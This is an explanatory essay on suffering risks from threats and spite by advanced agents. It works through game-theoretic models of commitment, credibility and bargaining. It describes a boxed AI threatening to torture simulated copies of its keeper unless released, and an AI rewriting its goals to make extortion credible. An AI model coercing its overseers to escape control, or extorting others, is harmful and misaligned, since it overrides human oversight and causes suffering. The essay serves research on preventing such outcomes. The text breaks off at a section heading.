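# Threats and spite by advanced agents as a cause of suffering on a cosmic scale

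## What threats, spite and s-risks are

An s-risk, or suffering risk, is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond all the suffering on Earth so far. The term came into use in the 2010s in discussions about artificial intelligence (AI) and space settlement, which could put far more resources and minds within reach of a single agent. An agent here is anything that pursues goals, such as a person, a state, a company or an AI system.

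Suffering on that scale could be accidental or deliberate. An agent might threaten to cause it to win a concession, then carry out the threat when the other side refuses. Or an agent might act from spite, which means wanting, at least under some conditions, to frustrate what others want as an end in itself. Most of the ideas needed to think about either case come from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

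### Threats, warnings, promises and offers

An agent (the threatener) makes a threat when it announces that it will harm another agent (the target) unless the target makes a concession, and carrying out the harm would leave the threatener somewhat worse off. For example, a restaurant guest makes a threat when he tells the owner that he will spend the evening posting false reviews unless his meal is free. Writing the reviews would take up his evening and gain him nothing, and he would not consider writing them if the owner had no way to respond.

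A neighbour who says the ice on the lake is too thin to walk on is giving a warning, because the ice will break whatever the neighbour wants. People can also warn about their own conduct. An employee with a better-paid job offer who tells her manager she will leave unless her pay goes up is giving a warning, because without the raise she would be better off leaving.

Promises concern benefits, and the person who makes a promise has to deliver the benefit if the promise works. If a father tells his daughter that they will go swimming on Saturday if she tidies her room, and she does, he has to take her, even though he may no longer want to. A threat that works requires almost nothing more from the person who made it. For example, a guest who threatens to write bad reviews unless his meal is free doesn't have to write them once he gets the meal. An ordinary offer leaves both sides where they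 were before if it is refused, as when a baker asks three pounds for a loaf and the customer walks on.

The line between a threat and an offer depends on what would have happened otherwise, which can be unclear. Suppose a man has cleared the snow from his neighbour's drive every winter for free, and this year says he will stop unless she pays him fifty pounds. He is threatening her with a loss compared with the winter she expected, but selling her a service compared with a winter in which they had never met. His demand also looks like an offer if we judge it by what he owes her and he owes her nothing.

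The choice of comparison matters most when the speaker created the bad situation. A kidnapper who "offers" to release a hostage does improve the family's position compared with what it was just after the kidnapping. An agent that builds a weapon and then offers not to use it in exchange for concessions could call itself a trader on the same grounds. A workable test is whether the agent would do the harmful thing if the other party could not respond. The kidnapper would not take a hostage from a family that could neither pay nor learn of the kidnapping. A factory owner who pollutes a river to save money on filters would pollute it regardless, so when he asks the people downstream to pay for filters, he is closer to making an offer, even if the offer is objectionable. The test requires knowing the agent's motives, which agents have reason to hide.

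### Commitment, credibility and the disagreement point

Suppose a threatener demands a concession worth 10 to it and threatens the target with a harm of 100. The threatener would lose 2 by carrying out the harm, and the target gives in with probability 0.8. For simplicity, assume the target also loses 10 by conceding.

| Outcome | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Target gives in | 10 | −10 |
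| Target refuses, threatener walks away | 0 | 0 |
| Target refuses, threatener carries out the harm | −2 | −100 |

Once the target has refused, the threatener does better by walking away (0) than by carrying out the threat (−2). A target who works this out has good reason to refuse. The threat then lacks credibility, because a threat is credible only if the target believes the threatener will carry it out. A bluff can therefore be credible, while a sincere threat is not if the target doubts it.

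The usual remedy is a commitment, a step that binds an agent to a later action even if it would then prefer another. The restaurant guest could switch off his phone after paying a friend to post the reviews at midnight. An AI system might hand the decision to a program it cannot stop. If the target sees the commitment and believes it, the third row of the table no longer applies, and the target has to choose between losing 10 and losing 100.

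Commitment also changes the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if bargaining fails. Both get 0 without a threat, but a binding threat lowers this to −2 for the threatener and −100 for the target, and bargaining now starts from there. The baker's offer doesn't change the disagreement point, because a customer who refuses it loses nothing.

An executed threat is one that the threatener carries out because the target did not give in. In the example, it is a costly conflict, an outcome that every party likes less than some other outcome they could have reached. Both parties would have preferred no threat at all, and both would also have preferred that the target give in, the threatener by 12 and the target by 90. Yet with these numbers, one target in five refuses, and a threatener that has actually committed itself then carries out the threat.

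Intelligence alone does not remove the causes of conflict between agents. In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, DiGiovanni grants that an AI would have an incentive to avoid a conflict that leaves every party worse off afterwards, but he writes that the known causes of war between rational human actors would apply to AI systems too, insofar as game theory describes them.

### What counts as an s-risk

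The early definitions of s-risks compared future suffering with past suffering. Daniel's introductory talk *S-risks* (2017) defined s-risks as risks of severe suffering on a cosmic scale, vastly exceeding all suffering on Earth to date. *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Althaus and Gloor, 2016), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, first used a similar threshold, but the version edited in 2019 instead counts suffering that is significant relative to the future suffering we expect and could do something about.

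The two definitions can give different results. If humans settled a million planets and each ended up with about as much suffering as Earth has today, that would plainly be an s-risk under the older definition, but under the newer one it would depend on what else the future is likely to contain. The older definition is simpler, and most introductions keep it.

Daniel presented s-risks as a kind of existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had defined an existential risk as one that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Daniel rated risks by their scope (how many individuals they affect) and severity (how bad things are for each individual). Extinction ranks high on both, but an s-risk can rank higher, since it could affect sentient beings throughout the reachable universe and give them lives worse than no life at all.

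An s-risk is not necessarily an existential risk. Althaus and Gloor give the example of an event that would add 10²⁵ unhappy beings to a future that already holds 10³⁵ happy ones. This would be an s-risk, but it may reduce the potential of the future as a whole only slightly.

DiGiovanni cites a figure of about 70 billion land animals killed for meat in 2020. Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, does not count even factory farming on this scale as an s-risk, because an s-risk would have to involve several orders of magnitude more suffering than exists today.

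### Where threats and spite belong

Baumann sorts s-risks by how the suffering comes about. In incidental s-risks, an agent causes suffering as a side effect of pursuing some other goal, and either does not care about the suffering or will not make the sacrifices needed to avoid it. Factory farming is a smaller-scale example. In future, an AI might run detailed simulations of minds to predict how other agents will behave, or use vast numbers of digital workers that can suffer.

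Natural s-risks involve no powerful agent. Hunger, disease and predation among wild animals could exist on many planets, though Baumann finds little evidence that they do. If humans carried wildlife to other planets, the resulting suffering would count as incidental.

Baumann calls the remaining kind agential, meaning suffering that an agent causes on purpose. The agent might act out of sadism, hatred of other groups or a wish for vengeance, or might threaten worst-case outcomes in an escalating conflict. DiGiovanni adds a technical route, the "near miss". Most possible AI goals have nothing to do with suffering, but an AI trained to reduce suffering has the concept built into its goals, and a small error could make it try to increase suffering instead. He cites a low-stakes precedent at OpenAI, where a bug led a language model to produce the kind of output that people rated worst.

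Threats and spite both belong in this agential group, but they differ in motive. Daniel separated conflict from evil intent, using an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* as an illustration. In it, an operator named Matt wants Greta, a human mind copied into a computer, to run her owner's house. When she refuses, he speeds up time for her, so that she spends months in solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. Matt wants her to obey and has no interest in her suffering as such.

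That is the position of a threatener, who prefers not to carry out the harm. A spiteful agent prefers to carry it out. If the agent in the example gains 0.05 for every unit the target loses, harm worth 100 brings it 5, which is more than the 2 it loses by carrying out the harm, so it wants to go ahead after a refusal. The same is true for any gain above 0.02 per unit.

A small amount of spite therefore makes a threat credible, as a commitment would, because a target who knows about the spite has no reason to suspect a bluff. Spite can also make concessions useless. If the agent's spite is unconditional, it still gains 3 by doing the harm after the target has conceded, so by the test given earlier, its announcement is closer to a warning than to a threat. If the agent is spiteful only toward those who refuse it, conceding does prevent the harm.

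Spite is also different from sadism, although the two can occur together. A sadist wants the victim to suffer, while a spiteful agent wants the victim's preferences to be frustrated and might be satisfied with ruining a project even if its owner never finds out. The distinction matters less for s-risks because most beings strongly prefer not to suffer, and frustrating that preference means making them suffer. DiGiovanni notes that training may favour spiteful preferences in AI systems, much as evolution did in some humans.

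### How high threats rank among s-risks

The Effective Altruism Foundation, whose research continues as the Center on Long-Term Risk, holds that threats by powerful AI agents, or by humans with AI assistance, against altruistic values may be among the largest sources of expected suffering. Expected suffering is the amount of suffering multiplied by its probability, so even an unlikely event can be a large source if it would be bad enough.

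An AI that is indifferent to humans has no obvious reason to want anyone to suffer, and would more likely ignore or displace them. Conflict can give it a reason. Althaus and Gloor observe that a faction without compassion can extort a compassionate one by threatening to bring about the outcomes its target most wants to prevent.

Suffering on a factory farm is a by-product of producing cheap meat, and the farmer would usually be content with less of it. A threatener, by contrast, chooses a harm according to how bad the target would find it. Carrying out a threat could therefore cause far more suffering than spending the same resources on something that causes suffering only as a by-product.

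The other grounds concern technology. The Cold War showed that threats can endanger a whole civilisation, and more powerful technology increases the harm that an agent can threaten. Advanced AI systems might also be able to make more believable commitments than any human can, for instance by letting others inspect their code to prove what they will do. That ability would help with honest contracts as well as threats, so it could do good as well as harm.

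There appears to be no published estimate of the probability of s-risks from threats. Baumann leaves open how likely and how severe the different kinds of s-risk are. He describes his examples as informed guesses and says that together they may cover only a small fraction of s-risks. The careers advice group 80,000 Hours writes in *S-risks* that nobody knows how likely such outcomes are. It guesses that the probability of outcomes worse than extinction is "very low", and much lower than that of extinction itself. Daniel, though, thought s-risks were not much less likely than extinction from AI. Threats rank highly because of people's judgement, mostly within a small field. 80,000 Hours estimates that fewer than 50 people work explicitly on s-risks.

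The judgement has also changed. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page describes the Center's 2020 agenda on conflict as still influential, especially for its work on how agents bargain. But the Center's more recent *Model Persona Research Agenda* extends the concern to motives for creating suffering outside conflict, such as spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness. It adds that no specific path to catastrophe stands out as particularly likely. This is compatible with ranking threats high, but the agenda does not confidently rank them that way.

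### General doubts and the replies to them

Daniel argues that the worry about suffering on a cosmic scale depends on only two developments that people already discuss for other reasons, artificial sentience and AI far more capable than humans. Many people at first find the worry too speculative to take seriously, and Daniel admits that he did too, since humans cannot yet travel to Mars. He thinks this reaction is unreliable because people judge probability by how easily an example comes to mind, and unprecedented events have no examples.

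Another reply is that s-risks are disjunctive, meaning that any one of many routes could lead to one. If ten independent routes each had a probability of 1 per cent, the chance that at least one would occur is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 per cent. Althaus and Gloor cite psychological research in which people underestimated such combined probabilities. The Center for Reducing Suffering makes the same case in *Non-Negligible*, and notes that proving digital minds impossible would leave the risk from industrial animal farming largely unchanged.

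The arithmetic is right, but it makes the argument look somewhat stronger than it is, because many routes share a condition, such as the settlement of space. In the extreme case where one shared condition decides all ten, the total stays at 1 per cent. Even where the reply succeeds, it supports concern about s-risks in general but gives no reason to rank threats near the top. The more routes there are, the smaller the share of any one of them may be.

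It is also uncertain whether simulated minds can suffer at all. Daniel says that most contemporary views in the philosophy of mind allow for artificial sentience in principle, while DiGiovanni calls the question philosophically controversial. Baumann (2017), in an introduction to s-risks, considers digital sentience possible but by no means certain, and points out that there is no reliable way to detect it in systems very unlike human brains.

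A threat to make simulated minds suffer may work even if such minds cannot suffer, because the target may give in if it believes that they might. If they cannot, carrying out the threat would hurt nobody. Uncertainty about whether simulated minds can suffer therefore matters more for how much suffering an executed threat would cause than for whether threats would work. This uncertainty does not apply to threats against humans and animals.

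Another worry concerns tiny probabilities. Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that even a small chance of infinite reward justifies belief in God. In a modern variant, Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for a modest sum and promises an infinite repayment tomorrow. Multiplying the repayment by its probability favours paying, which most people take as a sign that something is wrong with the calculation. In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Hiller and Hasan (2023) look for a solution within classical decision theory, through a proposal they name after "many muggers". Others would ignore probabilities below some threshold, though any threshold seems arbitrary.

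Writers on s-risks mostly answer that their case does not depend on such numbers. Daniel contrasts Pascal's reliance on one ancient collection of books with a forecast that draws on all the available evidence. *Non-Negligible* points to mechanisms that have already caused mass suffering, including tyranny, indifference and war. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* adds that people routinely insure against risks of one in a million, so a risk at least that probable should not be dismissed as a Pascal's mugging. These replies are reasonable, but they work only if the probability is above some such level, and nobody has shown that it is for threats. An altruist who lets huge stakes outweigh any improbability is also an unusually easy target for a threatener.

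People who agree on every probability might still disagree about priorities. In the question-and-answer session *AMA Tobias Baumann, Center for Reducing Suffering*, Baumann distinguishes the weight someone gives to suffering relative to happiness from the ratio of happiness to suffering they expect in the future. He guesses that the moral weight explains more of the disagreement over s-risks than the forecast does. *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering, extinction* (Knutsson, 2025) considers astronomical suffering together with extinction, personal disasters and the loss of possible good, partly because measures against one may make another more likely.

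## An AI that threatens to create suffering minds

An AI with enough computing power to run simulated minds can threaten to make them suffer unless an agent that cares about suffering gives it what it wants. It needs no weapons or access to the target's territory, because it can carry out the threat on its own hardware.

### The threat from inside a box

The best-known version of this threat is a thought experiment that Stuart Armstrong posted online in 2010, *The AI in a box boxes you*. It extends an older one by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In Yudkowsky's set-up, as Vice's *How a Superintelligent AI Could Convince You That You're a Simulation* describes it, a highly intelligent AI is confined to a "box", a virtual world, and talks with a person through a text interface. The question is whether the person could talk with it for hours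 without being manipulated into opening the box.

In Armstrong's version, the AI tells the person, Dave, that unless he lets it out, it will create several million conscious copies of him and torture each one for what the copy will experience as a thousand years. Dave may or may not care what happens to copies of himself. The AI adds that every copy will begin in exactly the situation Dave was in five minutes ago and live through the same conversation. It will torture only the copies that refuse to let it out. Finally, it asks Dave how certain he is that he is outside the box.

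The second step turns a threat against others into a threat against Dave himself. If there are three million copies and one original, and Dave cannot tell from his experience which he is, he might put his chance of being the original at about one in three million. The philosopher Adam Elga defended this kind of reasoning in *Defeating Dr. Evil with Self-Locating Belief* (2004). Elga's villain learns that a duplicate of him exists and will be tortured unless it surrenders. Elga argues that the villain should consider himself equally likely to be the duplicate or the original, and should therefore surrender. If Elga is right, the threat can work even on someone who cares about nobody else.

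Armstrong's AI would have trouble carrying out its threat. A text conversation carries very little information about a person's brain, and millions of detailed simulations would need far more computing power than anyone would have reason to put in the box. The AI also has little reason to run the copies, since it can claim to have run them and Dave cannot check. And if it can predict Dave, it knows before making the threat whether he would respond by switching it off. If he would, making the threat would be a mistake.

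Dave could also respond by promising that if people one day build a friendly AI with much more computing power, he will ask it to run far more copies of this same moment and reward those that refused. He would then be more likely to be a copy awaiting a reward than one awaiting torture. This reply depends on his keeping the promise, though, and it would not reassure someone who thinks a thousand years of torture is much worse than any reward is good.

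Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) puts this threat in a wider category, mind crime, which is the mistreatment of morally important minds inside a computer. His main example is an AI that simulates people to study human psychology and then destroys them. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, lists two other reasons an AI might run such minds: blackmail, and making people outside the computer unsure whether they are simulated, as Armstrong's AI does. A comment in the group's discussion points out that mind crime would not stop humans from going about their lives. Confining the AI to a box doesn't protect the simulated minds, because they are inside the box too.

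Extortion is harder to recognise when an AI has other uses for simulated minds. An AI might already run painful simulations for its research and ask for payment to stop. If it would run them even if nobody could respond, the offer is a sale rather than extortion. But an AI that expects such payments has a reason to take up painful research, and a target may be unable to tell from outside whether the AI would have run the simulations anyway.

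### What would make the harm vast

Several million copies suffering for a thousand years each would add up to several billion years of torture. This may not be an s-risk under the older definition, which compares an outcome with all the suffering on Earth so far. More than a hundred billion people have lived, for a combined total of trillions of years, and the number of animals is far larger. Armstrong's threat would have to be several orders of magnitude larger to meet that definition.

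The threat could grow because conscious simulations, like any software, are easy to copy. The first might take decades of research, but the second needs only more hardware and electricity. An AI that can make one suffering mind can make as many as its computers can hold.

Simulated minds have no natural lifespan, and they could run faster than brains do. At a million times normal speed, a thousand subjective years would pass in under nine hours, leaving less time for anyone to intervene. Running one mind at that speed takes roughly as much computing as running a million minds at normal speed, so higher speed does not reduce the computing needed to produce a given amount of suffering.

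Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, mention that future technologies may also allow suffering more intense than anything animals have evolved to feel. They also discuss Carl Shulman's argument about civilisations that devote some of their resources to producing as much pleasure, or as much suffering, as possible per unit of energy. Shulman concluded that even a weak bias towards benevolence would lead to more of this pleasure than of this suffering, and could tip the overall balance towards happiness. Sotala and Gloor accept that this counts against a future in which suffering outweighs happiness, but add that some civilisations might produce suffering to extort agents that want to reduce it.

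The largest factor is space. Sotala and Gloor cite published estimates that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds and that humanity could eventually colonise tens of millions of galaxies. A trillionth of one star's capacity would be 10¹³ minds, about a hundred times the number of people who have ever lived. Even if insects can suffer, only about 10¹⁹ are alive at any moment, and one star could hold a million times as many minds. Ten million galaxies with a hundred billion stars each could hold about 10⁴³ minds. These capacity figures assume that minds can run on computers and that engineers could get close to the physical limits, so they show what might be possible rather than what to expect.

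Whether simulated minds would feel anything is disputed, but *Sims and Vulnerability* quotes an argument that they might. The argument is that consciousness is a property or product of the brain, brain cells obey the laws of physics, and a computer could in principle calculate their behaviour to any desired precision, so the calculation might be conscious too. A sceptic will answer that simulating a process does not reproduce its effects, just as a simulated storm makes nobody wet. A threatener can compensate for such doubts by threatening to create more minds. A target who thinks there is an even chance that the minds can suffer will care about two million of them roughly as much as about one million that certainly can.

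The AI in Armstrong's box doesn't have the resources of a star, so it could only threaten to cause the suffering later, after escaping and growing powerful. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an analysis of when extortion works, notes that commitment is hard to demonstrate if the threatener can act only in the distant future, long after the conflict is over. The largest threats are therefore the hardest for a still-weak agent to make believable. They are more plausible between agents that already control enormous resources, such as two AI systems that have each settled many stars.

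### Why agents who care about suffering are the natural targets

An extortionist needs to threaten something that takes few resources to do and that the target badly wants to prevent. This is hard to find for a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. It doesn't care about minds in pain, so threatening to create them wouldn't work. Someone could threaten to melt its paperclips, but they would have to get hold of them first, and the maximiser can guard its stock. Threatening to make new paperclips and melt them would fail too, because that would leave the maximiser no worse off than before.

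An agent that cares equally about suffering wherever it occurs cannot protect what it values in this way, because the threatener can cause suffering in a place where the agent has no power, such as a distant galaxy.

Many moral outlooks are vulnerable to such threats to some degree. Sotala and Gloor find that several, including classical utilitarianism, rights-based theories, and prioritarianism, which gives more weight to helping those who are worse off, each provide some reason to prevent suffering on this scale. Their adherents would differ in how much they would give up to prevent it. A classical utilitarian would compare the threatened suffering with the happy lives lost by conceding. Someone who believes that no amount of happiness can make up for torture might concede almost anything, which makes them a more attractive target.

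The threatener, on the other hand, has to be fairly indifferent to suffering. Suppose, as before, that carrying out the threat harms the target by 100 and the threatener by 2. If the threatener minded the target's harm even a tenth as much as the target does, it would lose 12 by carrying out the threat, more than the 10 it is demanding.

A threat to create suffering affects everyone who cares about suffering. They could agree to punish anyone who makes such threats, but they could also get in each other's way. Suppose an AI demands a payment of 1 from each of ten compassionate agents and will create suffering minds unless all ten pay. Each agent has a reason to refuse and hope that the AI settles for nine payments, and each knows that its own payment is wasted if another agent refuses. *Factors of extortion scenarios* concludes that giving in becomes less attractive in such cases, which makes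 this kind of extortion less feasible. That protects the ten agents if the AI understands it before making the threat. Otherwise, the threat fails and the AI creates the suffering minds.

### What the threat is worth to each side

The analysis of threats predates concern about AI, and most of it comes from the Cold War. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture he first gave in 1959, Ellsberg (1968) described blackmail as a game in which the target can comply or resist, and the threatener can then accept the result or punish. He treated blackmail and deterrence as the same activity, coercion.

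In the running example, the target loses 10 if it complies. If it resists, it loses 100 when the AI runs the suffering minds and nothing when the AI doesn't. If the target thinks the AI will go ahead with probability *p*, it loses 100*p* on average by resisting, so it should give in when *p* is above 10/100. This threshold is sometimes called the target's critical risk. It is low here because the harm is ten times the demand, so even a target who thinks the AI is probably bluffing may give in.

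The figure holds only if giving in prevents the harm. If the target sees a 5 per cent chance that the AI will run the minds even if the target gives in, the chance after a refusal has to be above 15 per cent for giving in to make sense. The calculation also leaves out future threats. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that giving in encourages others to make threats, so the target can lose much more than the amount demanded. If giving in now leads to another 20 of expected losses later, the critical risk rises from 10 to 30 per cent.

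If the AI has bound itself to carry out its threat after a refusal, it gains 10 when the target gives in and loses 2 when the target refuses. If the target gives in with probability *g*, the AI gets 10*g* − 2(1 − *g*) on average, which is positive when *g* is above 2/(10 + 2), or one sixth.

When *g* is 0.8, the AI expects to gain 8 from concessions and lose 0.4 carrying out failed threats, for a net gain of 7.6. The target expects to lose 28, of which 8 is the average cost of conceding and 20 is harm from executed threats. The 8 is a transfer from the target to the AI, so their combined expected loss is 20.4, nearly all of it suffering.

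The AI's calculation leaves out the harm of 100 to the target. If the AI could cause a thousand times as much suffering at the same loss of 2 to itself, it would still gain on average from making threats whenever the chance that the target gives in was above one sixth. Just above that level, the AI would carry out almost five of every six threats. With a harm of 100, the target would suffer about 83 per threat on average, while the AI would gain almost nothing.

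This is why it matters whether minds can be copied with few extra resources. Suppose ten times the harm also takes ten times the resources. The AI then loses 20 whenever the threat fails, and needs the target to give in with probability above 20/30, or two thirds. If harm always scaled this way, the AI would rarely benefit from threatening more suffering than it needs to overcome the target's doubts. But if it can multiply the minds with almost no extra resources, it can respond to a sceptical target by making a bigger threat. A target who sees only a one in a thousand chance that the threat will be carried out will refuse to give up 10 to avoid a harm of 100, but should do so to avoid a harm of 20,000. Pascal's mugging presents the same difficulty, with a promise in place of a threat.

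*Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example of how a target might make a threat less profitable. Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice demands $1,000 from Bob and has a button that would leave him with nothing, but pressing it would cost her $500. If she would press it whenever Bob refused, her threat pays only if he gives in with probability above one third. If Bob also has a button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, and he is certain to press it if she presses hers, a failed threat costs Alice $2,500. She then needs him to give in with probability above 71 per cent. Bob's button would help him only if Alice believed he would press it, and pressing it would cost him money too.

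In a real dispute, the threatener could not see any of these numbers and would have to guess what the target fears and believes. Ellsberg concluded that successful blackmail is ultimately an art, outside the scope of logic, because such estimates are subjective.

### Why a failed threat is not worth carrying out

Once the target has refused for good, the AI does better by leaving the computers off than by spending 2 to run the minds, as the earlier table of outcomes showed. Thomas Schelling, whose book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) shaped most later work on the subject, regarded this lack of incentive to follow through as the defining feature of a threat.

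*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a local market. If he stays, carrying out the threat only wastes her money.

Ellsberg called this the built-in implausibility of threats and listed four ways around it. Three of them change what the threatener will do, or what the target thinks it would be rational for the threatener to do:

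- It can bind itself irrevocably, for instance by handing the decision to a program it cannot stop.
- It can put up a forfeit. If the AI deposits 3 with a third party and loses the deposit should it back down, then backing down costs 3 and going ahead costs only 2.
- It can leave the target unsure what would be rational. The AI might hint that it has a scientific use for the simulations, so that going ahead may cost it nothing.

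The fourth is to seem irrational, or actually to be so. Ellsberg's example of the latter was Hitler.

An AI might also be able to rewrite its own goals, which humans mostly cannot do. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* that an AI could give itself a strong dislike of breaking its word. In the example, a dislike worth 3 would have the same effect as the deposit. The AI would make this change because, by its current goals, being able to make a believable threat is worth 7.6 on average and being unable to make one is worth nothing.

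Miller and colleagues give three conditions under which an AI would probably want to change its own goals. It must expect the change to serve its old goals better, it must care how other agents treat it, and those agents must be able to observe its goals at least in part. An AI in a box would have trouble meeting the last condition, because Dave cannot read its code and, even if he could, he might not be able to tell a real change from a pretence. The target of a threat can use the same method by giving itself a strong dislike of giving in.

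It is also unclear why a target would want to check. Dave is better off if the AI cannot prove that it has bound itself, so he could refuse to look at the proof. Schelling made the related point that a threat has no effect on someone it doesn't reach, so a target can gain by being out of contact. The AI might answer that it has also bound itself to punish anyone who refuses to look. But Dave would need a reason to believe that, and he could refuse to look at that proof too.

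Carrying out the threat can be worthwhile even without a commitment in two common situations. The first is when the threatener expects to make more threats. If running the minds after one refusal raises the probability that later targets give in from 0.8 to 0.9, each later threat is worth 8.8 to the AI instead of 7.6. Over two later threats, the AI gains an extra 2.4, which is more than the 2 it lost by running the minds. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, members of the mafia may gain authority in this way, but in most cases a reputation for threats probably does the threatener more harm than good, because it makes others less willing to cooperate.

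In the second situation, the target may still give in after refusing. The AI could divide its threat into ten parts, each of which would harm the target by 10 and the AI by 0.2, and carry out one part to show that it would carry out the rest. This is worthwhile for the AI if it raises the chance of getting the concession by more than 2 percentage points. A threat to create suffering simulated minds is easy to divide, because the AI can run a thousand of them today and a million tomorrow. Some minds would then suffer even if the target eventually gave in.

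Schelling described threats that leave the outcome partly to chance. In the example, the target will give in if it sees more than a 10 per cent chance that the threat will be carried out, so the AI could commit to a lottery with a one-in-five chance of running the minds after a refusal. If the target were just as likely to give in, the expected harm would fall from 20 to 4, but the AI would be only 0.32 better off. It would be worse off if the weaker threat lowered the target's probability of giving in from 80 per cent to below about 77 per cent. An AI indifferent to suffering thus has very little reason to choose the milder threat.

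### Bargaining with threats in Nash's model

So far the AI has made a fixed demand. The mathematician John Nash asked how much a threatener could get if the two sides bargained instead. His paper *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) describes a game in which each player first chooses a threat, which it must carry out if there is no agreement. The players then learn each other's threats, and each states what it demands. If both demands can be met together, both players get what they asked for; otherwise, both carry out their threats.

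Nash understood that players would not normally want to carry out their threats afterwards. He assumed that something forces them to, so every threat in the model is a commitment.

The threats determine the disagreement point, and the bargain depends on how much each side gains relative to that point. Nash's solution is the agreement that maximizes the product of the two gains. When the players are dividing something worth the same to both, such as money, the product is largest when their gains are equal.

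Suppose an AI and a compassionate agent have 100 to divide. With no threats, each gets nothing if they fail to agree, so they split the 100 evenly and each gains 50.

Now suppose that only the AI can make a threat, and that carrying it out would take 100 from the target and 2 from the AI. If they fail to agree, the AI gets −2 and the target gets −100. An agreement is now worth 202 to the two of them together, which is the 100 they have to divide plus the 102 they avoid losing. Each gains half of this, or 101, compared with not agreeing. The AI therefore gets −2 + 101 = 99 and the target gets −100 + 101 = 1, instead of 50 each.

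No simulated mind suffers in this outcome, because both sides know all the payoffs and know that the AI cannot back out, and the target would much rather have 1 than −100. The AI gets almost everything because it would have carried out the threat if the target had refused. In this model, the concession depends on how much more the threat would hurt the target than the AI. Here that difference is 98, and half of it, 49, moves from the target to the AI.

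Even if there were nothing to divide, the AI could get the same 49 by demanding it as a payment. The demand of 10 in the running example is therefore small by Nash's standard.

If the target could make an equal threat in return, each side would get −102 without an agreement, and the split would go back to 50/50. Neither side would gain anything from its threat, and failing to agree would now be a disaster for both.

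In the model, a threatener also has no reason to threaten cosmic-scale suffering against a target with little to give. If there is 100 to divide, threatening a harm of 102 is enough to take all of it. Threatening more makes sense if the target has more to give up or, unlike in Nash's model, doubts that the AI will carry out the threat.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade. In both, two parties negotiate over how to share the benefit of avoiding an outcome that is worse for both, though in extortion one of them created the possibility of that outcome.

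### Why some threats fail

The target in Nash's model always gives in, whereas the target in the running example refuses one time in five, and all the harm the AI carries out follows those refusals. The AI's power to harm explains why it gets a concession, but something more is needed to explain why suffering occurs. The two sides might commit to incompatible demands, or the target might refuse all threats as a policy. The simplest cause is that the AI doesn't know exactly whom it is threatening.

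The figure of 0.8 could arise if the AI has bound itself completely to carrying out its threat, but targets differ in how far they believe it. Suppose their estimates of the chance that it will go ahead are spread evenly from zero to 50 per cent, and the AI cannot tell the targets apart. When it demands 10, everyone who puts the chance above 10 per cent complies, which is 80 per cent of them. The rest wrongly believe the AI is probably bluffing, so they refuse and it runs the minds.

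The AI could make fewer mistakes by asking for less, but it may not want to. Sechser describes the same problem for states in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*. A state that makes threats wants the largest concession it can get, but it also wants to avoid war, which larger demands make more likely. The table shows this tradeoff for the AI, assuming that the target loses as much from a concession as the AI gains.

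| Demand | Chance that the target gives in | AI's expected gain | Expected harm from executed threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 4.3 | 10 |
| 10 | 80% | 7.6 | 20 |
| 24 | 52% | 11.5 | 48 |
| 40 | 20% | 6.4 | 80 |

The AI gains the most by demanding 24. At that level it carries out nearly half of its threats without making any error, since it expected the failures and accepted a loss of 2 for each. A threatener that cared about the suffering would demand much less. Other assumptions about what targets believe would give other numbers, but the AI will accept a high rate of failure whenever it loses little from each failure and larger demands still succeed fairly often.

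If the AI could see what each target believed, it would ask each one for slightly less than the most that target would give up. It would then collect about 25 on average, more than twice as much as before, and would hardly ever have to run the minds. The targets' average loss would also be about 25, compared with about 60 when the AI asks everyone for 24. Better information would leave both sides better off once a threat had been made, but it would also make threats more profitable and so give agents more reason to make them.

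## Two agents that commit before they know each other's demands

The AI in the previous case could bind itself, but its target could not. If both can, each gains by going first. A threatener that binds itself first will usually get its concession, while a target can make the threat pointless by binding itself to refuse and letting the threatener know before it commits. But if each binds itself without knowing what the other has done, the threatener carries out the harm, even though neither was wrong about the payoffs.

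In *The Commitment Races problem*, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) describes such situations as commitment races, in which each agent gains by binding itself before it learns what the others have bound themselves to. He argues that this gives every agent a reason to commit too early, and that the result can be disastrous for all of them.

### Why it pays to go first

The argument is about consequentialists, by which Kokotajlo means agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences. Such an agent does not care how its options came about. If a man sets fire to a consequentialist's house and then offers to sell her water, she compares the price of the water with the value of the house. The fact that he started the fire does not affect her decision unless paying him would encourage more fires.

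Kokotajlo calls consequentialists bullies because they will threaten anyone they expect to give in without retaliating. He also calls them cowards because they give in to credible threats, since by that point giving in has the better consequences. Concern for their reputation can stop them from giving in, as when a child refuses to hand over his lunch money because he would then have to hand it over every day. Kokotajlo thinks this concern is usually strong enough in ordinary life because the stakes are low, but it may not be when a single threat is terrible enough.

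An agent gains by committing first if its opponents will back down. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel wins, because the other driver can now only swerve or crash.

The same thing happens when agents divide something. Suppose two agents have 100 to share, and each can commit to taking either 60 or 40. If both commit to 60, they get nothing. If one commits to 60 and the other learns of this before committing, the other does best to take 40, so the agent that commits first gets 20 more than the other.

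### What "first" means

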